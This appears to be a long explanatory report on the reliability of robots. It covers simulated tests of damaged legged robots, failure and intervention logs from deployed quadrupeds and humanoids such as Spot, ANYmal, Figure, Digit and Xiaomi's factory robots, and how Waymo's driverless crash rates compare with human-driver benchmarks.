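Simulation lets researchers test legged robots in conditions that would quickly wreck real ones. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) simulated damaged versions of two Unitree robots, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1. They weakened up to three leg joints to between 25 and 80 percent of normal strength, added up to 30 percent to the body's mass and made the feet more slippery. The Go2 versions made 145,920 runs over stairs, slopes, boxes and rough ground, and the H1 versions made 109,072.

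Iqbal and Kumar wanted to find out which terrain a damaged robot could still cross. Testing each Go2 four times on every hazardous terrain took 36 runs and caused 17.5 falls on average. Their alternative was to run the robot twice on easier ground, then predict its performance on the hazards from how other damaged robots had done. This caused 0.05 falls per Go2 and ranked the hazards equally well, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result for the humanoid was similar.

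Better predictions also let the robots accept more missions. Iqbal and Kumar set a limit of 5 percent on how often a planner could choose a route that the robot was unlikely to complete. Planners that predicted the outcome of each route turned down 7 to 8 percent of the Go2's missions, compared with about 32 percent for a planner that had learned only which route to prefer. But Iqbal and Kumar calculated success on a route by multiplying the results for each stretch of ground. They did not simulate a robot walking a whole route or use a physical robot.

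A simulated test can also show which combinations of movement and ground make a robot fail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model*, trained one controller for Unitree's G1 humanoid to copy human movements while adapting its steps to a height map of the ground. They tested five movements on 11 terrains, with 30 trials of each combination. The robot completed 94.0 percent of the 1,650 trials and fell in 2.4 percent. In the other 3.6 percent, it stayed upright but strayed too far from the intended movement.

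The robot did well on most combinations and badly on a few. It completed 99 percent of its walking trials but only 82 percent of its running trials. It succeeded in 30 percent of runs up 15-centimeter steps and 43 percent of cartwheels on the same steps. A robot that mostly walked would therefore succeed more often than the 94 percent average, while one that often ran up stairs would succeed much less often.

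The 11 terrains also did not include narrow footholds, holes or slopes steeper than 13.5 degrees, although the controller had trained on slopes of up to 30 degrees. The team ran the same controller on a real G1 for 35 types of movement, but presented those runs as demonstrations and gave success rates only for the simulation.

### Failures outside the simulator

In Zhu and colleagues' trials at a deep gap, a controller that almost never failed in simulation failed most of its real attempts. Importance sampling could not have corrected this, because the simulator had the wrong physics for a foot landing on an edge. Sampling more simulated gaps would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. Similarly, the driving tests that gave software perfect knowledge of its surroundings could not reveal a failure to detect a pedestrian hidden by glare, no matter how many scenarios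 they sampled.

Defenders of simulation reply that it finds defects before the public does. The roundabout fault in Autoware.Universe supports their argument, because the developers could confirm and fix it without knowing how often it would occur on real roads. Hodge and colleagues also cite earlier research in which even a crude simulator exposed bugs in a robot's navigation software. A simulator too crude to estimate a failure rate can still be useful for finding faults, as long as engineers check that the real system has them too.

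This is a good reason to search for edge cases in simulation, but it doesn't justify trusting a low simulated crash rate. A company could earn more trust by publishing a predicted rate of minor crashes before it starts service in a new city, then comparing it with the actual rate. Minor crashes happen often enough to check the prediction within a reasonable time. A close match would support the simulator's model of ordinary traffic, but it would provide little evidence about the rarest and most serious crashes.

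## Failure logs from legged robots at work

Laboratory trials of walking robots usually last minutes, but a robot that works for a customer may run for hundreds or thousands of hours, on floors and with parts that nobody prepared for a test. Its records can therefore show worn joints, rare obstacles and how much help it needs. Most published figures come from the robots' manufacturers, who give much more detail about how much work the robots did than about how often they failed.

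### How often Spot falls

Boston Dynamics says its four-legged robot Spot averaged "hundreds of hours" between falls with the controller it used until about 2024. The company did the counting itself and does not state the exact average, the number of falls, or whether the hours include time spent standing still.

That controller used model predictive control, in which a computer predicts how the robot will move over the next moments and chooses the action with the best predicted result. Spot ran dozens of these predictions at once, each with a different sequence of steps suited to the ground and any obstacles. It scored and compared them all in less than a millisecond, then carried out the sequence with the highest score.

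To prevent falls in an edge case, engineers had to change the scoring rule, which could make Spot perform worse elsewhere. One such case was a customer's plant where Spot had to step over the rim of a container that catches spilled liquid, on a floor that might be wet or greasy. Running dozens of predictions also used a lot of computing power and energy.

The company then used a neural network for the part that was hardest to program and kept the model-based controller for the rest. It trained the network by reinforcement learning in more than a million simulations. Engineers checked in simulation that the new network did better in specific situations, such as on very slippery floors, and no worse in hundreds of others. They then installed it on a fleet of test robots that run day and night, together logging more than 2,000 hours a week.

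When a test robot falls, the engineers try to recreate the fall in a simulator. If they can, they add the situation to the network's training or to its tests. This method leaves out falls that the simulator cannot reproduce, such as those caused by tangled vegetation.

Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, both in its own fleet and at customers' sites, but gives no new rate, although its test fleet is large enough to measure one. If robots running the old controller averaged 300 hours between falls, the fleet would fall about 20 times in three weeks of testing. With a controller that halved the rate, it would average ten falls, and the test would have about an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95 percent confidence.

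A fall every few hundred hours can still mean many falls across a large fleet. In an invented example, 1,500 robots each walk four hours a day and average 300 hours between falls. Together they walk 6,000 hours a day and fall about 20 times, although each robot falls only about once every 75 days. The manufacturer's repair department would probably notice the falls much more than the owner of a single robot.

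The real Spot fleet seems to have walked much less than that. When Boston Dynamics described the new controller, its robots were covering almost the circumference of the Earth every three months, or about 440 kilometers a day. At 3.6 kilometers an hour, that is about 120 hours of walking a day, so at one fall per 300 hours, a robot somewhere in the fleet would have fallen every two or three days.

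According to Boston Dynamics' yearly reviews, Spot inspected more than 130,000 pieces of industrial equipment in 2022, and customers automated more than a million data captures in 2023. At a Michelin plant, Spot's inspections led to 72 work orders in six months. These totals are good evidence that customers get useful results, but the reviews do not count falls or missed readings, so nobody can work out a success rate from them.

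### Interventions in the forest

University researchers have published a much fuller log for ANYmal, the other well-known four-legged inspection robot. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 missions in which the robot mapped trees in Finland, Britain and Switzerland between May 2023 and July 2024. An operator marked out a plot, and the robot found its own way through it. A second person followed with a remote control and took over if the robot was about to hit something or got stuck. The researchers counted these takeovers as interventions, treating all commands within ten seconds as one.

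The missions had 67 interventions in total over 2.8 hours and 4.1 kilometers, or about one every two and a half minutes. Three missions had none. Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds, so the robot drove itself for more than 90 percent of the time. A forester deciding whether to leave the robot alone would need the intervention rate rather than that percentage.

Undergrowth seems to have made the robot need help much more often. It needed help every 33 meters in Wytham Woods near Oxford in June, where plants stood about half a meter high, and every 67 meters on the mostly clear plots in Finland. The team had also changed the robot, its sensors and some of its software in between, so undergrowth may not explain the whole difference.

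Two of the worst failures barely show in the totals. In Finland, the robot sank up to its body in a bog, and the team had to end the mission. In Switzerland, it tripped in dense undergrowth and fell. That fall is not among the 67 interventions because a person was driving the robot, in an area where the team could not use it autonomously. The researchers also chose plots that the robot could enter, so their rates apply to the easier parts of these forests.

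Even with a complete log, the mean time between interventions depends on how it is calculated. For each mission, Mattamala and colleagues averaged the lengths of the autonomous stretches, including the last one, which ended with the mission rather than an intervention. The first Finnish mission had two interventions in 576 seconds. Their formula gives a mean of 176 seconds, while dividing total time by the number of interventions gives 288. For a Swiss mission with no interventions, their formula gives the mission's full length of 458 seconds, but the rule of three gives a 95% lower confidence bound of only about 153 seconds.

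### Parts loaded and boxes moved

Two of Figure's humanoids completed an 11-month pilot at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). They took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts loaded and 1,250 hours of running time, in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. BMW Group confirms that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars.

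Figure set targets of an 84-second cycle time, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99 percent of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift, but it does not report how well the robots met them. iFactory's *Humanoid Robots on the Factory Floor*, a page from a software vendor, presents placement accuracy above 99 percent as an achieved result.

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or about one every 150 seconds of running time. The robots may have been slower than the target or spent much of the time waiting for the production line. A ten-hour shift at that pace has 240 cycles, so even a robot that placed the parts correctly in 99 percent of cycles would make two or three errors per shift. To meet the target of no interventions, it would have to correct those errors itself.

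Figure reports that the forearm failed more often than any other part of its robot, but does not say how many times. The forearm had to fit three joints and a circuit board into a small space that also got hot. The board passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure 03, engineers removed the board and the moving cables and connected the motor controllers directly to the main computer.

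BMW has described the work more modestly than Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock. In February 2025, Adcock wrote that a "fleet of robots" was "performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, reports BMW's reply that a single robot at a time was practicing with parts outside production hours. In March, the work moved into live production, still with one robot doing one limited task. The 1,250 hours equal only 125 ten-hour shifts, enough to cover about half the working days in 11 months. By the later totals, the robots did real work at the plant, but those totals do not support Adcock's February claim.

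Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, lifts plastic totes from mobile robots onto conveyors at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO in Flowery Branch, Georgia. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) dates the pilot there to late 2023 and the commercial contract to June 2024. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* argues that automation is a liability if it cannot keep up its performance over thousands of cycles.

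Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* reports Agility's figure of about 98 percent accuracy over those totes but doesn't define an accurate move. If the figure is the share of totes that Digit moved correctly, about 2,000 of them went wrong. That success rate would fall short of the 99 percent or more that, according to Money Today, Parness of Amazon Robotics wanted for large fleets. The figure also doesn't distinguish a dropped tote from one placed slightly crooked, which would cause much less trouble.

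Agility's fleet software records the mean time between incidents, so the company should be able to publish more. Investing News Network's *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* puts the robots' total operation at more than 65,000 hours. That is enough to measure a mean time between incidents of up to about 680 hours to within 20 percent. The hours come from several customers and the 100,000 totes from one warehouse, so dividing totes by hours does not give Digit's speed.

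Agility's commercial operation also appears to be small. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), from the investment site Nexithon Technologies, reports that the company had three robots at its main customer and $174,362 in revenue in the first half of 2026, based on the site's reading of Agility's stock-market filing. It also cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that at most a few thousand are doing work.

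### Success rates in Xiaomi's car factory

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, has published success rates for the same factory task at two different times. Its humanoid takes nuts from a feeder and sets them on a fixture in time with the production line. ITZine's *Гуманоидный робот Xiaomi закручивает 9 из 10 гаек на автомобильном заводе* explains that the robot must align the nuts' grooves precisely while magnetic forces disturb its grip. A cycle succeeds only if the nuts on both sides are in place, according to the Russian article *Гуманоидные роботы Xiaomi уже работают по 8 часов на заводе* (2026).

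In March 2026, the robot worked for three hours at the line's fastest pace, 76 seconds per cycle, and succeeded in 90.2 percent of cycles. At that pace, it would have completed about 142 cycles and failed in about 14. If the cycles were independent, the 95 percent interval for its true success rate is roughly 84 to 95 percent. If the two sides failed independently and equally often, each would have succeeded about 95 percent of the time.

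By July, the success rate had reached 98 percent, compared with about 99 percent for people, according to Chip.pl (2026). The share of failed cycles had fallen almost fivefold in four months. At the March pace of about 379 cycles per eight-hour shift, a robot at 98 percent would leave nearly eight failures per shift for someone to deal with, compared with nearly four for a person at 99 percent.

Chip.pl points out that Xiaomi has not explained how it counted attempts, how often people intervened or how long repairs took. Readers need the same details about the human figure. A person who sets a nut badly may notice and correct it within seconds, and the comparison is unfair if that counts as a success for the person but a failure for the robot. Xiaomi could find out quite quickly whether the gap is real, since about 1,000 cycles, or under three shifts, are usually enough to tell a 2 percent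 failure rate from 1 percent.

In July, the robot also began sorting the side panels of center consoles and folding empty containers, and it succeeded about 90 percent of the time at both tasks. The panels are large and flexible and can bend or catch on the box as the robot lifts them. Xiaomi gave the robot force sensors so that it could detect when a panel caught, change position and try again.

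### Whole shifts

In November 2026, Xiaomi published a video of its humanoids sorting console panels through an eight-hour shift. Each panel had to go into the right slot of a rack, in the order of the cars on the line. The Insider's *Человекоподобные роботы Xiaomi впервые отработали восьмичасовую смену на автозаводе компании* reports that two humanoids shared the work, which lasted 8 hours and 5 minutes, and stopped twice to charge. One dropped a panel, and a wheeled robot picked it up.

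Xiaomi claimed that the robots had met the station's daily demand. Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) notes that Xiaomi did not publish the number of panels, the success rate or the number of interventions. The video is labelled "Autonomous, 100x Speed", so the whole eight-hour shift would take less than five minutes to show. Even if nobody intervened during the shift, the rule of three would only show with 95% confidence that the mean time between interventions at that station is at least about 2.7 hours.

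The Chinese company AGIBOT ran a longer and less predictable shift in the same month, livestreaming six of its G2 robots as they staffed a convenience store in Shanghai for 24 hours. The G2 has a humanoid upper body on wheels, so the test provides little evidence about walking, but it shows how humanoid work can go wrong outside a factory. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) reports that four robots did their jobs adequately and two did not.

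The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin on its route. It left the bin there, wandered off its route and out of the shop, and failed to return to its position. Full bins are common in a busy shop, but the robot evidently had no reliable way to deal with one, and this single edge case made it fail its shift. The robot that checked and filled the shelves could not keep up with sales.

AGIBOT's total of 1,730 completed tasks does not reflect either problem because it excludes tasks the robots failed or never started. Of the completed tasks, 683 (39 percent) were greetings. Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026) adds that the testers deliberately put obstacles in the robots' way and asked them to tell sugared cola from sugar-free. It also notes that AGIBOT did not say how many people had supported the robots or how much maintenance cost.

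The same model did far better in a tablet factory. AGIBOT claims a success rate of 99.99 percent over 64,828 operations, according to Chip.pl, which would mean six or seven failures. AGIBOT counted the results in both places and may have used different definitions. But a factory station has nearly the same parts in the same places all day, whereas customers in a shop move things, fill bins and empty shelves.

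### Why the record does not match that of cars

These logs measure different things, so they cannot supply one failure rate for legged robots or for humanoids.

| Deployment | Who counted | Exposure | Published failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, earlier controller | Manufacturer | Not stated | One fall per "hundreds of hours" |
| ANYmal in forests | University researchers | 2.8 hours, 4.1 km | 67 interventions |
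| Figure 02 at BMW | Manufacturer | 1,250 hours | No count |
| Digit at GXO | Manufacturer | 100,000 totes | About 2 percent, undefined |
| Xiaomi's nut station, March | Manufacturer | 3 hours | 9.8 percent of cycles |
| Xiaomi's panel station, November | Manufacturer | 8 hours | One dropped panel, no full count |
| AGIBOT in a shop | Manufacturer, on a livestream | Six robots for 24 hours | Two robots judged inadequate |

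Companies that run driverless cars in the United States have to report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. There is no known public record of this kind for legged robots. American employers must report deaths and serious injuries at work to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whatever machine was involved, but if a robot falls down a staircase without hurting anyone, the fall may never appear in a public record. Without such reports, nobody outside a company can check whether it has published all of its robots' falls.

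Digit has also run for far fewer hours than Waymo's cars. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles would take about 11 million hours, or about 170 times Digit's 65,000. Car crashes also have an established human benchmark, whereas Xiaomi's 99 percent for people at one nut station is one company's figure for one task.

Safety standards for balancing robots are still being written. Agility is working on two of them, according to Investing News Network: ISO 25785-1, the international draft for dynamically stable robots, and ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, a technical report for the United States and Canada. Such standards must address robots that cannot be made safe just by switching them off, but they could do so without requiring manufacturers to publish how often their robots fall.

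When its sensors detect a person nearby, Agility's new Digit 5 can move away, stop or sit down, and a separate safety controller oversees its response. Sitting reduces the distance it can fall, but the robot has to detect the person first and stay balanced on the way down. Agility says an earlier Digit passed an independent safety evaluation on a customer's production line, against standards that OSHA administers. Such an evaluation can find dangerous design faults, but it does not measure how often the robot will fail to detect someone.

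Agility intends Digit 5 to work among people without the physical barriers that have separated its robots from workers until now. Most of the 65,000 hours therefore provide little evidence of how often Digit will bump into or fall on a person.

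## Crash records of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes how far its driverless cars travel and, like every US operator, must report their crashes to NHTSA. Anyone can therefore calculate its crash rate and compare it with a human benchmark, the estimated crash rate for people driving on comparable roads. Waymo's cars have had about 82 percent fewer injury crashes than expected from Waymo's own benchmark, and a study by an insurance-industry institute also found a large reduction, using different methods. There is much less evidence on deaths, and the comparisons cover only surface streets in a few cities with little snow.

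### How the comparison works

The crash data come from reports filed under the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Even a slight touch counted until June 2025, when NHTSA set damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. The reports need cleaning before anyone can count crashes, because companies file updates and two companies sometimes report the same crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), started with 1,692 reports on driverless and test cars from July 2021 to December 2024, which described only 977 separate incidents.

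Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing its reported crashes by its rider-only miles, which include trips with nobody in the car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked. Police data also do not count such vehicles as involved in a crash.

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers use police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet's own crash rate is also a count of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make it look about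 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Waymo does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments because no estimate of underreporting exists for them. If some of those crashes also go unreported, the comparison makes Waymo look worse relative to human drivers than it should.

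The last adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's center and two in its suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving in the center. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving in the center should be compared with a human rate of 4.8. Waymo does this calculation with many small map areas. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages.

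### Peer-reviewed results at 56.7 million miles

Waymo's researchers compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million rider-only miles, through January 2025, with human benchmarks (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, *Traffic Injury Prevention*). Waymo's rates were significantly lower for crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death.

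The researchers also sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96 percent fewer of these collisions with an injury (95 percent interval of 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer with an airbag deployment (76 to 98 percent). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, as were single-vehicle crashes and secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision.

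Kusano and colleagues found no type of crash that was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers. A rare type could still be somewhat more common without the difference showing up in so few crashes.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided, from which the approximate crash counts can be calculated. The intervals below are calculated as if the benchmark were known exactly.

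| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

In the first row, the benchmark is about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or about 58 over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 3, which is 95 percent fewer. If crashes happen independently, a count of 3 could come from a true average as low as 0.62 or as high as 8.77. Those averages are about 1 and 15 percent of 58, so the reduction is between 85 and 99 percent.

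This interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark or in the sorting of crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and it marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the total would rise to 8 and the reduction would fall to 86 percent. The injury row depends somewhat on the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the expected number would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and Waymo would still have had 74 percent fewer.

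Totals since the service began could hide a recent decline in safety, because the software, the cars and the streets have changed. Comparing Waymo's successive releases gives a rough check. The release for the end of 2025 covered 170.7 million miles, and the next one added about 101 million. The added miles included 61 injury crashes, compared with about 358 predicted by the benchmark, and 32 airbag crashes, compared with about 159. These are reductions of 83 and 80 percent, much the same as before. The number of serious crashes did not rise, though the benchmark predicts about 20 more. Late police reports may change that count, and the added miles also include earlier driving in Atlanta that the previous release left out.

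The reduction varies greatly between types of crash:

| Injury crashes by type | Waymo | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 |

Waymo's cars had only 48 percent fewer rear-end crashes than the human benchmark. In that benchmark, about half the vehicles in rear-end crashes hit the one in front and half were hit from behind, so a car that never hit anyone but was hit as often as other cars would have about 50 percent fewer of these crashes. Waymo's record is close to that, which suggests that its cars almost never hit the vehicle in front but are hit from behind nearly as often as human-driven cars.

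Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected for human drivers. That count is too small to show whether Waymo has fewer of these crashes, because the uncertainty interval runs from 68 percent fewer to about 31 percent more.

### Fatal crashes

Waymo's cars have now driven almost the 275 million miles required by Kalra and Paddock's zero-death test, but the test assumes no deaths over that distance. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless or test cars from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. News reports describe at least two involving Waymo cars in 2025. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and then another car hit the rider. Neither account suggests that the Waymo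 caused the crash, but the benchmark for human drivers also includes crashes that were not their fault.

The human drivers studied by Teoh and colleagues were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. (Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 is lower partly because it counts deaths, while this one counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo has had only two, that is 67 percent fewer, but the 95 percent interval runs from 96 percent fewer to 21 percent more. A third fatal crash would change the estimate to 50 percent fewer. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatalities separately.

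Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that it avoids many of the mistakes that kill people now, such as speeding. The simulations cannot show new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause, because all the original crashes involved cars driven by humans.

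Another 100 million miles on the same streets would not show how safe the cars are elsewhere. Waymo limits its comparison to surface streets because it has few freeway miles so far. In the regions that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. The record also includes little driving in snow.

### Company data and independent checks

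Waymo supplies the mileage, writes the crash reports and employs the researchers who developed the benchmark. The company says that federal law requires it to report crashes, that its papers were peer reviewed, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. These checks make it difficult to hide an injury crash, but they guard less well against favorable choices in the method. Someone without a stake in the result is better placed to test those choices.

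Teoh and colleagues provide the most useful independent check. Three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They discussed any case on which no two of them agreed. They classified only 22 percent of the 736 crashes as definitely or possibly reportable. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without correcting for crashes that people fail to report.

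Waymo had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer than the roughly 203 that human drivers would have had (interval 60 to 75 percent). The 203 is based on an average human crash rate across all the cities, but human mileage was divided among those cities differently from Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives about 192 crashes and a reduction of 67 percent, so the mix of cities makes little difference.

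The reduction varied much more between individual cities, from 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on two crashes in about half a million miles, which is too little data to draw much of a conclusion.

The study is not completely independent of Waymo, because it uses the company's mileage and crash descriptions. Two of its three authors had also helped Waymo's researchers write guidelines for such studies. It is still a preprint, although its authors have submitted it to a journal.

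Relying on company descriptions can lead a study to misidentify which vehicle struck the other. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the descriptions and checked its answers against separate fields in the federal files. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model, which saw only the company's description, recognized this in seven. Jang therefore used the contact data to decide which vehicle had struck the other. Teoh and colleagues had to decide from the descriptions, so they may have missed some crashes in which a Waymo hit another road user.

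Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include every operator. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The same was true of single-vehicle crashes in most versions of the analysis. These results agree with the large reductions Waymo reports for both types. They do not show how often any company's cars crash, because the same mix of crash types could occur at any overall crash rate.

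Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with crash reports, because people who want compensation have a reason to file them. Liability claims also reflect responsibility, since they are made against the party who may be at fault. In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate committee that the company's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The figures come from a study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was limited to drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features. The claims data are separate from crash reports, but Waymo again took part in the analysis.

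A matched case-control study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, found more mixed results. According to Jang, they compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human drivers, matching them on conditions such as lighting and the vehicle's movement. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent as those of human drivers at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as frequent when turning.

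The study is weak evidence about Waymo's current cars, although its result for turning seems to contradict Waymo's record at intersections. It grouped self-driving cars with cars that have driver assistance, and Waymo's cars with those of many other companies. It also took crashes of automated cars from files that include very minor contacts, but took human drivers' crashes from police reports. The study is still a good reason to examine driving in low light separately, which Waymo's yearly mileage data do not allow.

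### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

In early 2026, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee about how Waymo presents its record. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a copy of a Verge article, reports that the group found no passengers in the car in 45 percent of Waymo's crashes, and that about 80 percent of the crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30 percent nationally.

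An empty car has nobody in it to get hurt, so it will have fewer injury crashes than a car with a driver even if it drives no better. Teoh and colleagues found that 48 percent of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of those with occupied cars. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in severity between crashes of automated cars and those of human-driven cars.

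Waymo replies that its injury figures include people in other vehicles and on the street, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is sitting behind them. Its reduction is 82 percent for both airbag crashes and injury crashes. This is a strong reply, because if empty cars accounted for most of the apparent benefit, the reduction in airbag crashes should be much smaller.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. In Jang's data, 28 percent of all driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44 percent of those with someone in the automated car. If all of Waymo's cars had carried people and injuries had risen in the same proportion, it would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183. The higher figure is still 72 percent below the benchmark. The estimate is approximate because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different hours, and because Jang's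 data include other companies.

Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but Teoh and colleagues point out that this benefit shrinks if robotaxis add traffic. At Waymo's present injury rate, its cars could add about 4.6 miles of driving for every human-driven mile they replaced before total injury crashes began to rise.

The Advocates' point about rear-end crashes confuses a share with a rate. In Waymo's latest figures, rear-end collisions make up 48 percent of its injury crashes but only 17 percent of those in the benchmark. Waymo still had about half as many rear-end collisions per mile as the benchmark. They make up a larger share of its crashes because its rates for other types of crash were even further below the benchmark. The share also depends on which crashes are counted. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes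 from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, or 62 percent. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, the share was 30 percent for Waymo and 31 percent for human drivers.

The group's figures make it reasonable to ask whether Waymo's cars brake in ways that following drivers don't expect. The driver behind is usually legally at fault, but an unexpected stop can still cause the crash. Understanding AI found that 24 of the 48 cars hit from behind had stopped at a stop sign or light, where any driver would have stopped. Another 13 were moving, and abrupt braking could have contributed to some of those crashes.

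Teoh and colleagues estimate that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than into human drivers' cars. The interval runs from 65 percent less to 3 percent more, so the true difference could be zero. The evidence is much clearer that Waymo's cars ran into others less often, by an estimated 91 percent. Jang found that, across all operators, automated cars hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit in the more serious rear-end crashes. That ratio alone cannot show whether automated cars hit others less or get hit more, because sudden braking would also lower it by increasing the number of hits from behind.

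Jang sees no sign of this effect, since automated cars were stationary when hit in 52 percent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human drivers. But a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it, so this figure does not rule out sudden braking. Waymo has speed traces from the seconds before each impact, which would be much better evidence.

### Which human drivers to compare with

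The human benchmark is an average of all drivers, including drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. This is a sensible comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, because robotaxis would share the road with these drivers or replace them. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a comparison with careful drivers. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, which is only an assumption, Waymo's rate would be 64 percent lower than theirs. Waymo says it cannot make this comparison directly because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

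It also says that no public data allow a comparison with taxi and ride-hail drivers. According to Witherite Law, a personal-injury law firm, an unnamed study that attempted one found that Waymo's cars had crashes with a serious injury or death at 1.5 times the rate of New York City's for-hire drivers, and at more than three times that rate in the Bay Area. Combined with Waymo's own count of three serious crashes, the first figure would make New York's for-hire drivers nearly 30 times safer than the average driver in Waymo's cities. A difference that large probably means that the study defined serious crashes differently. New York's slow traffic also makes its drivers a questionable benchmark for Phoenix. Still, being safer than the average driver does not show that a robotaxi is safer than a professional.

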